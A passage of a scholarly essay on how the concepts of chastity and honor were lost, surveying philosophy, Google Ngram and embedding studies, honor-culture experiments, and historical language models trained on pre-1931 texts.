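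Criticism of the double standard changed chastity as a value, though it could have led either to holding men to the rule for women or to releasing women from it. In the first century, Seneca the Younger complained that it was shameless for a man to demand *pudicitia* from his wife while he seduced other women. The English suffragette Christabel Pankhurst wanted to hold men to the rule, and in 1913 she campaigned for "Votes for Women and Chastity for Men". By the 1970s most critics wanted to release women from the rule.

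The charge of unfairness can't explain why women were freed from the rule instead of men being held to it, because either change would have been fair. Contraception and women's wages probably help to explain it, since they made it easier to free women than to restrain men. In the 1970s, German courts became reluctant to treat a wife's adultery as an insult that reduced her husband's guilt if he killed someone over it. Frevert thinks this was partly because of feminist criticism and new attitudes to marriage. The feminist critics objected to the husband's claim on his wife as well as to the unequal rule.

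Secularization took away a reason many people had for being chaste. People who believe that God forbids sex outside marriage need no other reason to abstain from it, so they may have none left if they stop believing in God. But people can stop believing something without learning that it is false, and no discovery of the 1960s showed that God had not commanded chastity. It is also uncertain whether secularization came first. In *The Death of Christian Britain* (2001), the historian Callum Brown argues that the churches emptied because British women stopped thinking of themselves in Christian terms in the 1960s. On his account, changes in how women saw themselves, including sexually, partly caused secularization. Roman wives also had to be chaste before there were any Christians, so religion can't be the whole explanation for chastity.

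Some beliefs that supported chastity turned out to be false. Nineteenth-century animal breeders, for example, thought that a female's first mate could influence her later offspring by other males, and some writers applied this to women. In the 1890s the Scottish zoologist James Cossar Ewart bred mares with a zebra stallion and then with horses, and found no trace of the zebra in the later foals. But few people who called a neighbor chaste were saying anything about this theory, and people with opposite beliefs about women could reach the same judgment. Hume and the Victorian doctor William Acton both expected women to be chaste, though Hume thought women needed a strong restraint because their desires were strong, while Acton thought most women felt little sexual desire.

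So the evidence mostly favors elimination, except perhaps for judgments that depended on a divine command. Williams's list of processes includes giving up a concept, as some feminists did with chastity, and drifting away from one, as many couples who moved in together in the 1970s seem to have done.

### People who still use the concept

Elizabeth Anscombe defended chastity in "Contraception and Chastity" (1972), four years after Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the Catholic ban on contraception. She thought the ban and the rest of Christian sexual morality depended on each other. If couples may deliberately make sex infertile, she argued, it is hard to say why only married couples should have sex, or what is wrong with sexual acts that could never produce a child. Anscombe took this as a reason to reject contraception. A reader who saw nothing wrong with contraception could use the same argument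 to conclude that sex outside marriage and sexual acts that can't produce a child were permissible too, which is roughly what many people did.

For her argument to work, Anscombe must distinguish contraception from having sex only on infertile days, which the church allows. She says that a couple who wait for infertile days are still performing an ordinary sexual act, whereas a couple who use contraception intend to change the act itself. Critics reply that both couples are trying to have sex without having a child, and that their methods differ too little to matter so much morally.

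Anscombe also rejected Hume's kind of explanation. She thought that widespread chastity would make people much happier, but that this was not what made it a virtue. In her view, honesty about property has value only because it is useful, while chastity has a "supra-utilitarian value", like respect for life. She compared this to our sense that a dead body is not something to put out with the rubbish. She wrote that a person can pick a mushroom on a walk and eat it without a thought, but that sex is never like that. If she is right, contraception and paternity tests could not make chastity obsolete. But the essay offers little to persuade someone who doesn't already share her sense of what sex is.

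Karol Wojtyła, later Pope John Paul II, gave chastity a more positive purpose. As Opatrný explains, he thought it lets people see each other clearly as persons and keeps them from using each other for pleasure. The Catechism of the Catholic Church, which draws on his work, defines chastity as the successful integration of sexuality within the person and also retains a traditional list of sins against it.

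Other theologians doubt that this is enough. The Jesuit James Keenan thinks that sexual ethics also needs justice, fidelity, care for oneself and prudence. Jennifer Herdt would drop the concept of chastity and speak instead of sexual temperance and marital fidelity, because she thinks chastity implies that sex makes people dirty. Opatrný replies that many cultures connect sex with defilement and that Christians did not invent the connection. But he too wants to revise the concept. On his account, a chaste person treats people with respect, especially those who are sexually vulnerable, and it is possible to be too chaste. He gives the example of a social worker who is too decent to repeat the obscene things a client has said to her, which lets the client use her embarrassment against her.

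The test for a reference shift gives a mixed result here. Augustine would say that a married couple who have sex only on days when the wife can't conceive offend against chastity, while the modern church allows it. If a faithful husband treats his wife merely as a source of pleasure, a Roman would have seen no failure of *pudicitia*, but Wojtyła would say he is unchaste. An unmarried couple who sleep together are unchaste according to Augustine, Aquinas, Anscombe and the Catechism. The Catholic concept therefore still covers much of what it did, though Catholics now give different reasons for it. Opatrný's version is further from the original, since few people in 1700 would have thought that a failure to repeat obscenities could come from too much chastity.

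American evangelicals have tried to keep a simpler version of chastity in use. Since 1993 several million teenagers have pledged to remain virgins until marriage. The sociologists Peter Bearman and Hannah Brückner found in *Promising the Future* (2001) that pledgers waited about eighteen months longer than other teenagers before having sex. The pledge had this effect only in schools where some students, but not too many, took it. The pledges against footbinding became more attractive as more families joined, but the virginity pledge seems to have worked partly by setting a minority apart. By contrast, the village of 1700 expected chastity of every respectable woman.

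Some families still use a concept closer to the one Lucretia's husband would have known. Clementine van Eck, who studied twenty honor killings by Turks in the Netherlands, explains that both men and women can have *namus*, a kind of honor. For a woman it means being chaste, and for a man it means having chaste women in his family. In Catholic teaching, by contrast, a man can lose his chastity only through his own conduct, not his sister's.

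## What word counts, surveys and experiments show

The peers and theologians who recorded their views on chastity were a small and unusual group. Psychologists have tried to get a broader view of moral change by counting words in millions of digitized books. They have also run experiments in which they insulted college students in a hallway and observed how the students reacted. These experiments tell us more about honor than the word counts do.

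### Virtue words in American books

Google has scanned millions of books, mostly from university libraries, and its Ngram Viewer shows how often a word such as "honor" appears in a given year's books, as a share of all the words in them. The psychologists Kesebir and Kesebir used these data to track moral words in American books from 1901 to 2000 in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined* (2012). They expected the words to become rarer because Americans had become more individualistic.

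Their first study covered ten general words, such as "virtue", "conscience" and "decency", and eight declined. Doll (2012) reported in The Atlantic Wire that six of the ten had already peaked by 1904. The second study covered the names of 50 virtues. Of these, 37 declined, including "honor", "purity", "modesty" and "fidelity", while a few, including "integrity", "fairness" and "tolerance", became more common.

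The fall of "honor" and the rise of "integrity" are consistent with people gradually coming to care less about standing and more about conscience. But "dignity" was one of the eight general words that declined, which counts against Berger's view that dignity took honor's place. Neither result is strong evidence, because both words have several uses. "Dignity" can mean a stately manner, and "honor" also appears in phrases such as "Your Honor" and "in honor of."

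"Chastity" was not among the 50 virtues. Underwood (2012), in *how not to do things with words*, explains that the Kesebirs chose their words with the help of a thesaurus and online workers, and objects that present-day associations are a poor guide to what people once cared about. Homer praised Achilles as "loud-voiced" because a leader had to make himself heard over the noise of battle, but few people today would list a loud voice among a leader's qualities. Chastity is an even better example, since many Americans in 1900 would have put it near the top of a list of women's virtues. People who have lost a concept are likely to leave it out when they list the words that matter.

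### Purity words from 1900 to 2007

*Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) used longer lists and included words of blame as well as praise. It tracked 304 words and word stems in English-language books from any country. Most came from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a set of lists that other psychologists had drawn up for five areas of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. A sixth list contained general words such as "good" and "evil". The dictionary puts words beginning with "chast" under purity and those beginning with "honor" under authority.

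Wheeler and her colleagues gave each term a score of 100 in the year it was most common and scored every other year as a percentage of that peak. They then averaged the scores in each list. If "chaste" was half as common in 1980 as at its peak, it scored 50 for that year. It counted as much toward the average as a far more common word like "clean".

Purity words declined steeply from 1900 to about 1980 and then recovered sharply, and general moral words followed nearly the same path. Authority words declined until about 1950, rose until the late 1960s and fell again. The authority trend is weak evidence about honor, because words for disobedience, such as "rebel" and "defy", rose and fell especially sharply. The results are averages for whole word lists, so there are no separate figures for honor or chastity.

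The words of praise and blame in the purity list rose and fell almost exactly together, with a correlation of 0.99. If writers had kept judging people by their purity but condemned them more often, words like "lewd" should have become more common and words like "chaste" rarer. It looks more as if writers, like Kyle's critic of chastity, stopped judging people by purity at all. But the list also includes words about dirt and disease, and a change in the kinds of books in the collection could have produced the same pattern.

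Prinzing, a researcher at Wake Forest University, extended the period studied for the Kesebirs' 50 virtues to 1800–2022 and reached a different conclusion. On average, the words became much rarer during the nineteenth century, stayed roughly level from about 1920 to the 1990s, and have since become more common. He found no significant change between 1900 and 1999. This is compatible with the decline of 37 of the 50 words, because he estimated the average change, and increases in a few common words can offset small declines in many rare ones. If he is right, most of the decline came before 1900, decades before chastity lost its influence.

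### Faults in the collection

Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) point out in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* that Google's collection has a defect: like a library, it usually holds one copy of a book whether thousands of people read it or nobody does. The name "Frodo" first appears in its fiction in the mid-1950s, when Tolkien published *The Lord of the Rings*, and then becomes rarer, apart from a few spikes. Millions of people were reading about Frodo during those years, but each new novel that didn't mention him reduced his name's share of the words.

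The collection also contains more and more scientific writing over the twentieth century. In the 1960s "Figure" became more common than "figure", presumably because scientific authors label their diagrams that way. Scientific articles seldom mention chastity, so adding more of them makes "chastity" look rarer even if novelists and preachers use it as much as ever. For example, the linguistics blog Language Log's *Lexico-cultural decay?* (2018) gives figures for "pew". The word appears 16,819 times in the books of 1900 and 27,767 times in those of 2000, but its share of all words roughly halved because the collection had grown so much.

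Underwood adds that nobody knows how the mixture of genres has changed. A decline in "fidelity" might only mean that publishers published fewer books of advice on conduct. That would be a different finding, though still an interesting one, since people who stop buying such books may have stopped caring about what is in them.

The later recovery of moral words is also doubtful. After 2000, Google relied less on library scans and more on digital files from publishers. In *More on trends in the Google ngrams corpus*, Language Log checked 14 moral and religious words that others had cited as declining, and all became more common in the last few years of the data. The change in sources can't explain why purity words began to recover around 1980, but it may explain much of the increase that Prinzing found after 2000.

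Some declines remain after closer checking. Younes and Reips (2019), in *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies*, recommend comparing several languages, synonyms and forms of a word, and repeating the count in fiction, which scientific writing affects less. They followed twenty religious words, such as "prayer" and "sermon", from 1900 to 2000. The words declined in American, British, German, Italian, French and Spanish books, and also in English fiction. So at least part of the decline in religious vocabulary is probably real. "Chaste" would be worth checking in the same way.

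### Why a falling count can't separate refutation from elimination

Word counts would not show why people stopped using a word, even if they came from a perfect collection of books. "Phlogiston" and "ell" both became rarer, though chemists had been wrong about phlogiston and drapers had made no mistake in measuring cloth by the ell.

The counts can also miss the loss of a concept. If historians write many books about dueling, "honor" may become more common in a country where nobody would fight for it. And people can keep a concept but use new words for it. The New Republic makes this point about "humbleness", which declined while "down to earth" became popular. A mother in 1950 who told her daughter to be "respectable" may have meant what her grandmother called chastity.

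### Words and the company they keep

Computer scientists try to detect changes in a word's meaning by looking at the words around it. A word embedding gives each word a position on a kind of map with many dimensions. A program adjusts the positions until words used in similar contexts are close together, so that "cat" is nearer to "dog" than to "treaty". If researchers make a separate map for each decade and rotate the maps to line them up, they can see which words have moved.

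Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used such maps to trace the moral tone of words from 1800 to 2000. For each decade, they averaged the positions of the virtue words and of the vice words in the Moral Foundations Dictionary, then measured how far other words were from these two averages. In their model, the probability that a word belongs to a group is proportional to *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is the word's distance from the group's average. For example, a word 1 unit from the virtue average and 2 units from the vice average has a 73 percent probability of belonging with virtue.

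The researchers left out each dictionary word in turn and had the model classify it. On maps of the 1990s, the model separated virtues from vices correctly 90 percent of the time. It also gave plausible histories for some words. "Slavery" began near the border between virtue and vice and moved toward vice, with a drop around the American Civil War, and "democracy" moved toward virtue.

In other results, a change in values is hard to tell from a change in meaning. "Candour" was one of the ten common nouns that moved fastest toward vice, although people still admire candor. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet calls her sister candid for seeing the good in everyone, but today a candid person is someone who speaks frankly. This new meaning may account for some of the word's movement. Xie and colleagues discuss a clearer case, "gay", which the model treated as morally irrelevant until recent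 times. They attribute the change to the word's newer meaning and leave to future research the question of how far changes in meaning and in moral sentiment affect each other.

The same problem would arise with "honor". Suppose that in 1800 it appeared mostly with words like "affront" and "gentleman", and in 1990 with words like "integrity" and "award". That would be good evidence that people had changed how they used the word, but it would be equally consistent with a reference shift and with Tocqueville's view that only the codes changed. Maps of this kind also give a word a single position, so they would blend "honor" in a duel with "honor" in a dinner invitation.

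This method has a further problem with honor and chastity. The Moral Foundations Dictionary lists both as virtues, so researchers would be using both concepts to measure how far they have been lost. Researchers could remove the two words from the list, but the remaining words would still reflect what psychologists in the early twenty-first century regarded as virtue and vice.

*An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021) presents a way to identify the texts in which attitudes to something changed. A historian could then read those texts and look for the reasons people gave.

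*Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) starts from what living people say when they see a word. Someone who sees "smoking", for example, may answer "unhealthy" or "bad". The researchers trained a model to estimate such associations from text and applied it to more than 20,000 concepts in American writing since the 1850s. The model's scores for how strongly people associate a concept with morality correlated at 0.67 with answers people gave between 2011 and 2018.

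In the groups of concepts studied, how common a word was had almost no relation to how strongly people associated it with morality (the correlation was 0.08). This is another reason to be cautious about word counts, since "honor" could become rarer while the people who still used it took it just as seriously.

The researchers checked the model's historical scores indirectly, because nobody can give a word-association test to people from the 1850s. They found, for instance, that countries had stronger and more negative moral associations when they were at war. They also say that their method describes moral change without establishing what caused it. If it showed that "chaste" had lost its moral associations, that would be some evidence that the concept was lost, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had refuted it. Researchers can ask a language model trained on old books to judge a new case,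 but they can't do that with a word's position on a map.

### Insults in a Michigan hallway

In the 1990s the psychologists Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett, Brian Bowdle and Norbert Schwarz tested whether insults still threatened a man's honor in the American South. They recruited white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. As a student walked down a narrow hallway, a man working for the researchers bumped into him and called him an "asshole". Other students were not insulted. "Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor" (1996) reports three experiments, with 83 students in the first and fewer than 200 in each of the others.

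In the first experiment, 65 percent of the insulted northerners looked more amused than angry, while 85 percent of the insulted southerners looked more angry than amused. The students then finished a story in which a man makes advances to another man's fiancée. Three-quarters of the insulted southerners ended it with violence or the threat of it, compared with a quarter of the southerners who had not been insulted. The insult made little difference to how northerners ended the story.

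The researchers also measured hormones in the students' saliva. Cortisol, which rises with stress, went up by 79 percent in insulted southerners and 42 percent in other southerners. In northerners it rose by 33 percent after an insult and 39 percent without one. Testosterone also rose most in the insulted southerners. In the last experiment, a very large man walked straight toward each student in a hallway too narrow for both. Southerners normally stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, but if they had just been insulted they waited until he was about three feet away. Northerners stepped aside at about six feet in either case.

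A man can be furious without thinking that he has been dishonored, so the students' hormone levels and their behavior in the hallway are better evidence of temper than of a concept of honor. Their beliefs about their reputations are better evidence of that concept. Southerners who were insulted in front of another student expected him to think them less manly. They seem to have believed, as Winchilsea did, that how a man responds to an insult affects his standing with other men.

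Cohen and Nisbett found something similar when they wrote to employers around the country as a fictitious job applicant. The applicant admitted that he had killed a man who had boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and then dared him to fight. Southern and western companies sent warmer and more helpful replies than northern ones. The replies showed no such difference when the applicant instead admitted to stealing cars. Some employers apparently counted defending one's honor as an excuse, which is a moral judgment rather than a rush of anger.

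Southerners who choose to study in Michigan may not be typical, and the researchers measured many things in small groups in these experiments, which makes chance differences more likely. Hans IJzerman, Wilco van Dijk and Marcello Gallucci tried a similar insult on 42 male train passengers in the Netherlands and published the results in 2007. Insulted men who strongly accepted norms of honor were angrier than those who didn't. This supports a connection between honor and anger at insults, but the sample was very small and the study didn't compare regions.

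Critics have also challenged Nisbett and Cohen's explanation for southern honor, which was that many southern whites descended from herders, who needed a reputation for toughness because their animals were easy to steal. In 2000 the criminologists Chu, Rivera and Loftin reexamined homicide rates in southern counties and found little support for this theory. But the students could have learned a code of honor from their families whether or not their ancestors were herders.

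If the results hold up, part of the gentleman's concept survived in the South long after dueling ended there. The northerners' amusement is weaker evidence that they had lost the concept. Wellington would not have challenged a journalist, and an insult from a stranger at a filing cabinet likewise might not affect a man's standing, even under a code he takes seriously.

### Honor across cultures

Psychologists now often distinguish between cultures of honor, face and dignity. In a dignity culture, people are supposed to have a worth that nobody can take away, as Berger thought modern people did. In an honor culture, people have to claim respect and defend it. In a face culture, respect depends more on keeping one's place in a stable hierarchy.

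These are generalizations, and Leung and Cohen (2011), in *Within- and Between-Culture Variation*, emphasize that people within each culture differ in how far they accept its ideals. In their experiments, the kind of person who was most helpful and honest in one culture could be the kind who was least so in another. So researchers can't take approval of revenge in a survey, for instance, as a sign of the same character everywhere. Some people may approve of revenge as part of a code that also requires them to repay favors, while others may approve of it without following any such code.

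Researchers have also questioned which societies belong in the honor category. Anthropologists such as Pitt-Rivers developed much of the theory in Mediterranean villages, but Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues (2024) examine whether the label fits the region in *Are Mediterranean societies “cultures of honor?”*, which compares honor across three parts of the world. We need comparisons like this to learn where people have lost the concept, because a village study from the 1950s can't show what people there think now.

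*Prototypes and Dimensions of Honor* compares what people in Turkey and the northern United States said when asked to describe honor. The two groups listed quite different features, but in both groups the features fell under self-respect, moral behavior, and social status and respect. The groups also gave similar ratings of how central and how personally important these categories were.

This result is surprising if honor is obsolete in the northern United States. The Americans still connected the word with status and respect, so its meaning may not have narrowed to integrity as much as it seems. But someone can describe a concept accurately without living by it. People who rate respect as important may also be thinking of the ordinary courtesy they expect from a waiter, not the respect a gentleman would risk his life to keep.

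### Whether speakers can take back the evaluation

Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter tested philosophers' intuitions about thick terms on larger groups of speakers in "Separating the Evaluative from the Descriptive" (2021). Suppose someone says that what Tom did was cruel, but adds that she doesn't mean to say anything negative about it. If the evaluation is only something listeners infer from the conversation, the speaker should be able to cancel it this way without contradicting herself.

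Willemsen and Reuter found that people judged canceling the evaluation nearly as contradictory as canceling something that follows from a word's meaning. They concluded that neither side's theory fits the results perfectly, but that the results favor the Semantic View, which Kyle defends. If the same were true of "chaste", the case for refutation would be stronger.

But Willemsen and Reuter tested words in everyday use, such as "honest" and "cruel", rather than obsolete ones such as "chaste". In later work with Lucien Baumgartner, they found that people can cancel praise more easily than blame. It sounds less contradictory to call someone friendly and add that you mean nothing positive by it than to call him rude and add that you mean nothing negative. The same was true of "good" and "bad", although nobody doubts that praise is part of what "good" means. So if people today could easily cancel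 the praise in "chaste", this might only be because praise is easier to cancel.

A better experiment would compare "chaste" with other words of praise, such as "generous", and compare people who live by chastity with people who don't. Suppose devout Catholics heard a contradiction in "Pamela is chaste, but I don't mean anything positive by that" and their secular neighbors didn't. The two groups might mean different things by the word, or the Catholics might find it hard to set aside their belief that chastity is good. The experimenters could try to separate these explanations by asking the Catholics about other things they firmly believe are good, such as prayer. If "Pamela prays, but I don't mean anything positive by that" sounded just as contradictory to them, their answers about "chaste" would be better evidence of their faith than of what the word means.

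## What language models trained on old texts do with lost concepts

We can no longer ask a villager of 1740 whether she finds "Pamela is chaste, but I don't mean anything positive by that" contradictory. Some researchers hope that language models can partly stand in for people like her. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and it can write answers to questions by predicting one word after another. A historical language model learns only from texts written before a set date. If those texts all come from a time when people still judged women by their chastity, the model may use the word "chaste" as those people did.

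### Models with a cutoff date

Researchers in Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each (the numbers adjusted during training). According to daily.dev, they trained the models from scratch on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. They started from scratch because an ordinary model retains what it learned from later texts. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt telling such a model to answer as if it were 1913 can fully remove its hindsight, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't un-know the war that followed.

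Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Mr. Chatterbox, by Trip Venturella, is much smaller and was trained on 28,035 Victorian books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists it as having 340 million parameters and a training cutoff of 1899.

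After this training, a model can continue a text but answers questions poorly, so its makers must train it to converse. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a present-day model, rate talkie's answers, and trained talkie toward the ones rated higher. Talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6, another present-day model. Venturella also used present-day models to write practice conversations for Mr. Chatterbox. Göttlich and colleagues say they both pretrain and fine-tune Ranke-4B only on texts from before each cutoff.

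The makers want their models to keep the value judgments of the period. The Ranke-4B team calls its method "uncontaminated bootstrapping". SourcePulse's *history-llms by DGoettlich* explains that this means interfering as little as possible with the judgments a model picked up from old texts. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie may offend people because it reflects the culture and values of its sources. Keeping these judgments is sensible for research, because a model that had learned to disapprove of the double standard would be little help to someone studying how people once defended it.

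A language model trained on old texts doesn't bring a lost concept back into engaged use. It can write that a woman has lost her honor, but it doesn't decide whom to marry or invite to dinner.

### How present-day norms get in

Modern text can get into the training data despite a cutoff date when a library has misdated a book or a modern editor has added an introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch such cases, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the current one has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. vintermann and DGoettlich (2025) discuss the same risk in an online forum. DGoettlich, one of Ranke-4B's makers, says the team drops documents with doubtful dates, uses the latest date when several are possible, and checks that the model learns facts from before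 the cutoff but not after it.

These checks detect facts better than values. A modern footnote might call a ruined heroine a victim of the double standard without mentioning a president or a war, so a test of historical knowledge would not reveal that the model was trained on it.

Scanning the books can also corrupt the text. Older text-recognition software garbles old print so badly that a model trained on its raw output performs only 30 percent as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Newer software is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserted modern facts.

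The conversation training brings in present-day norms most directly. Levine and colleagues admit that feedback from a modern AI makes talkie's behavior anachronistic, and report that the earlier version came out of this training "speaking in listicles". If the AI judge also preferred answers that were balanced and kind about unchaste women, talkie could have learned to be more lenient than its sources, which would be much harder to notice than a habit of making lists. The etiquette manuals may have the opposite effect. They are authentic, but their purpose was to tell readers how to behave, so they probably make the model more proper than diaries or novels would.

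A model also doesn't have a single point of view within its period. The historian Benjamin Breen, in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, calls talkie a "free-floating, mid-Atlantic ghost of 19th century print culture". If asked whether an engaged couple may be alone together, it may combine the views of an English bishop from 1840 with those of an American novelist from 1929.

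### Imitating the prose of 1914

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so a cheaper method would be useful. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) compares three methods. The first was to prompt GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, with passages from books of 1905–1914 and tell it to continue them in the same style. The second was to fine-tune a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on about two thousand passages from the same years. The third was to use GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

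They first had another program guess when each continuation was written, and compared these guesses with its guesses for real passages. They scored the difference between the two sets of guesses, with 0 meaning that the distributions were the same. Prompted GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example to imitate and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples didn't help. GPT-1914 scored 0.006 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.002.

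Human readers were harder to fool. The researchers chose 250 passages on topics that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again on such passages and asked experts whether each model's answers were plausible for 1914. The experts accepted 48 percent of the answers from ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64 percent from GPT-4o and 80 percent from the fine-tuned model. But they found the task difficult and often disagreed, partly because they had to decide how prejudiced a writer of 1914 should sound.

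The researchers then showed new experts four answers to each question and asked which one came from a real book. The experts picked the real one 56 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent of the time. By guessing, they would have picked each 25 percent of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require pretraining on period texts. However, they did not test GPT-1914 with human readers, and they say it wrote less coherently than the larger models.

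General models have since improved a great deal. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. On questions that asked for a passage suited to a particular writer and date, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, GPT-6 Astra 71.4 and the conversational version of talkie 32.9, on a scale where real passages average 90. But talkie's base model did best on a test of how much probability each model gave the real answer compared with false or anachronistic ones. So the general models are much better at writing something suitable when asked, even though talkie better predicts what people were likely to write.

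General-purpose language models tend to exaggerate whatever now seems strange about the past. They put "thee" and "thou" into nineteenth-century dialogue where nobody would have said them, and they can make female characters "exaggeratedly pious". A student who asked such a model about chastity might overestimate how often Victorian women talked about it.

### ProgressGym

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt to model moral change over a much longer period. The researchers worried that AI systems trained on people's present preferences would entrench current moral mistakes, and they wanted to test methods for keeping up with changing values or predicting them. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained Meta's Llama 3 further on it, producing a small and a large model for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They then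 scored the models on 19 dimensions of value, using about five thousand questions.

One of the researchers' methods extends past trends. If the model for one century rates the first of two answers higher and the model for the next century rates the second higher, this method predicts an even stronger preference for the second in the century after that. It did better than simply following current values in some tests and worse in others. The researchers describe their results as exploratory.

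We can learn little about lost concepts from the project. Llama 3 had already been trained on a great deal of modern text before the researchers trained it on any from the thirteenth century. They also used another model to clean the old texts, with instructions to translate "ancient English" into modern English. This is a serious problem for a historian of chastity, because people used to call a chaste woman "honest". The cleaning model could either leave the word, which now means something else, or replace it. If it replaced the word, the historical model's training data no longer showed how people had used it.

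The models for different centuries scored much alike on questions about moral foundations, such as harm and purity. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. But the models all started from Llama 3, which could also explain the similarity, and the researchers acknowledge that their models can reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

A fixed set of dimensions also can't easily record the loss of a concept. If people come to care less about purity, their purity score falls, but someone who has no concept of chastity doesn't hold a low opinion of it. Qiu and colleagues see a related difficulty with new concepts. They think new concepts drive much moral progress but are hard to predict by extending trends.

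Later teams, including those behind talkie and Ranke-4B, trained their models from scratch instead. Tianyi Qiu, who led ProgressGym, continued to study the original worry. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), he and other colleagues reported that ideas in people's conversations with ChatGPT became less diverse after new versions were released. They considered this consistent with a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs and then reinforce them.

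### Testing the words themselves

No published study seems to have tested how a historical model uses "honor" or "chastity". *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), the nearest study, had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete twelve sentences about moral questions, such as one about a married woman who takes a paying job when her husband can already support the household. The researchers left explicit moral words like "honor" and "chastity" out of the prompts so that each model had to supply its own verdict and a reason.

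Underwood and colleagues suggest a way to study manners that would also suit moral vocabulary. A researcher could take pieces of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure the probability a model assigns to each one when it is labeled as coming from another decade, country or kind of book. They think none of the models they tested is good enough yet to be a firm basis for this experiment.

A simpler version could test whether "honor" has shifted in reference. Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie, with the same design but on text from the modern web. Suppose we gave both models the words "By taking a lover, she lost her" and "By cheating at cards, she lost her", and recorded the probability that the next word is "honor". These numbers are invented:

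| Model | After "taking a lover" | After "cheating at cards" |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 20% | 1% |
| Modern twin | 3% | 3% |

Results like these would suggest that a woman's honor used to depend specifically on her sexual conduct and no longer does. Researchers could try hundreds of variations, including cases that no surviving letter mentions. They could also train a model for each half century, since *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues) found that even modest collections of old text can produce useful models of changing meanings.

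The model trained on modern text would need careful handling, because the web contains many old novels and discussions of them. The test would show only when people said that a woman had lost her honor, not whether they were right.

McDowell argued that nobody could apply a word like "chaste" to new cases as the villagers of 1700 did without grasping the values behind it. A historical model that could do this might seem to be a counterexample, since a program doesn't care whether anyone is chaste. But McDowell could reply that the model had learned the villagers' values, along with their vocabulary, from texts full of praise and blame. To refute him, someone would have to extract from the model a neutral description of when the word applies that an outsider could use.

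### Reporting a concept and judging by it

Most people who ask a language model about chastity will use a general-purpose one, trained on Augustine, Victorian conduct books, feminist histories and recent advice columns. To predict these texts, the model has to learn both how a preacher would continue a condemnation of an unchaste woman and how a historian would continue a description of that preacher. Its developers then have to decide, in later training, which of these voices it should use to answer questions, because learning to predict text doesn't settle this.

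If they do it badly, the model might condemn a user's sister in the preacher's voice, or it might be so cautious that it won't explain what the preacher meant. GPT-4o had a milder form of this problem in the 2025 study. Underwood and colleagues found that up to a fifth of some models' answers contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which no writer of 1914 would have included.

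Anthropic's constitution (2026) sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, and they allow Claude to answer within a framework when the context makes the framework clear. For example, Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it. By the same rule, it could tell a student that an unmarried couple who sleep together are unchaste in Catholic teaching. This would be a disengaged use of "unchaste", and the student would normally understand that Claude wasn't endorsing the teaching.

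A man might tell a language model that his sister has lost her honor and ask what his family should do. He is asking for a judgment to act on, and his family may still live by a code of honor. A model that answered according to that code could help get the sister killed. Whatever "honor" means, the model should treat his message as a sign that she may be in danger.

Anthropic says in the constitution that by words such as "good", "wise", "virtuous" and "ethical" it means "whatever these words normally mean". This is simplest if everyone's ethical talk refers to the same thing, but Anthropic grants that the truth may be messier. For example, ethics may depend on culture, or ordinary ethical talk may be systematically confused. Anthropic leaves these questions open because it thinks people can try to be good without first answering them.

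Relying on a word's normal meaning is reasonable for "good", which people have used in much the same way for centuries. It is less simple for "virtuous", because in 1790 a virtuous woman was normally a chaste one. Anthropic presumably has the present-day meaning in mind, but Claude learned the word from texts of both periods.

### "She has lost her honor"

Suppose a young English widow called Harriet took a lover in 1790. She deceived nobody and broke no promise, but her neighbors found out and stopped visiting her. One of them wrote in a letter, "She has lost her honor." Today, a reader finds the letter and asks a language model whether this was true.

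If the concept of a woman's honor was refuted, the model should say that the sentence was false. The neighbor claimed that taking a lover made Harriet deserve less respect, and it did not. The model can still confirm that she had a lover and lost her friends, just as a modern chemist can confirm that the wood burned. But it should be wary of saying that Harriet kept her honor, because that would suggest that women did have an honor that depended on whether they took lovers, and that hers was intact.

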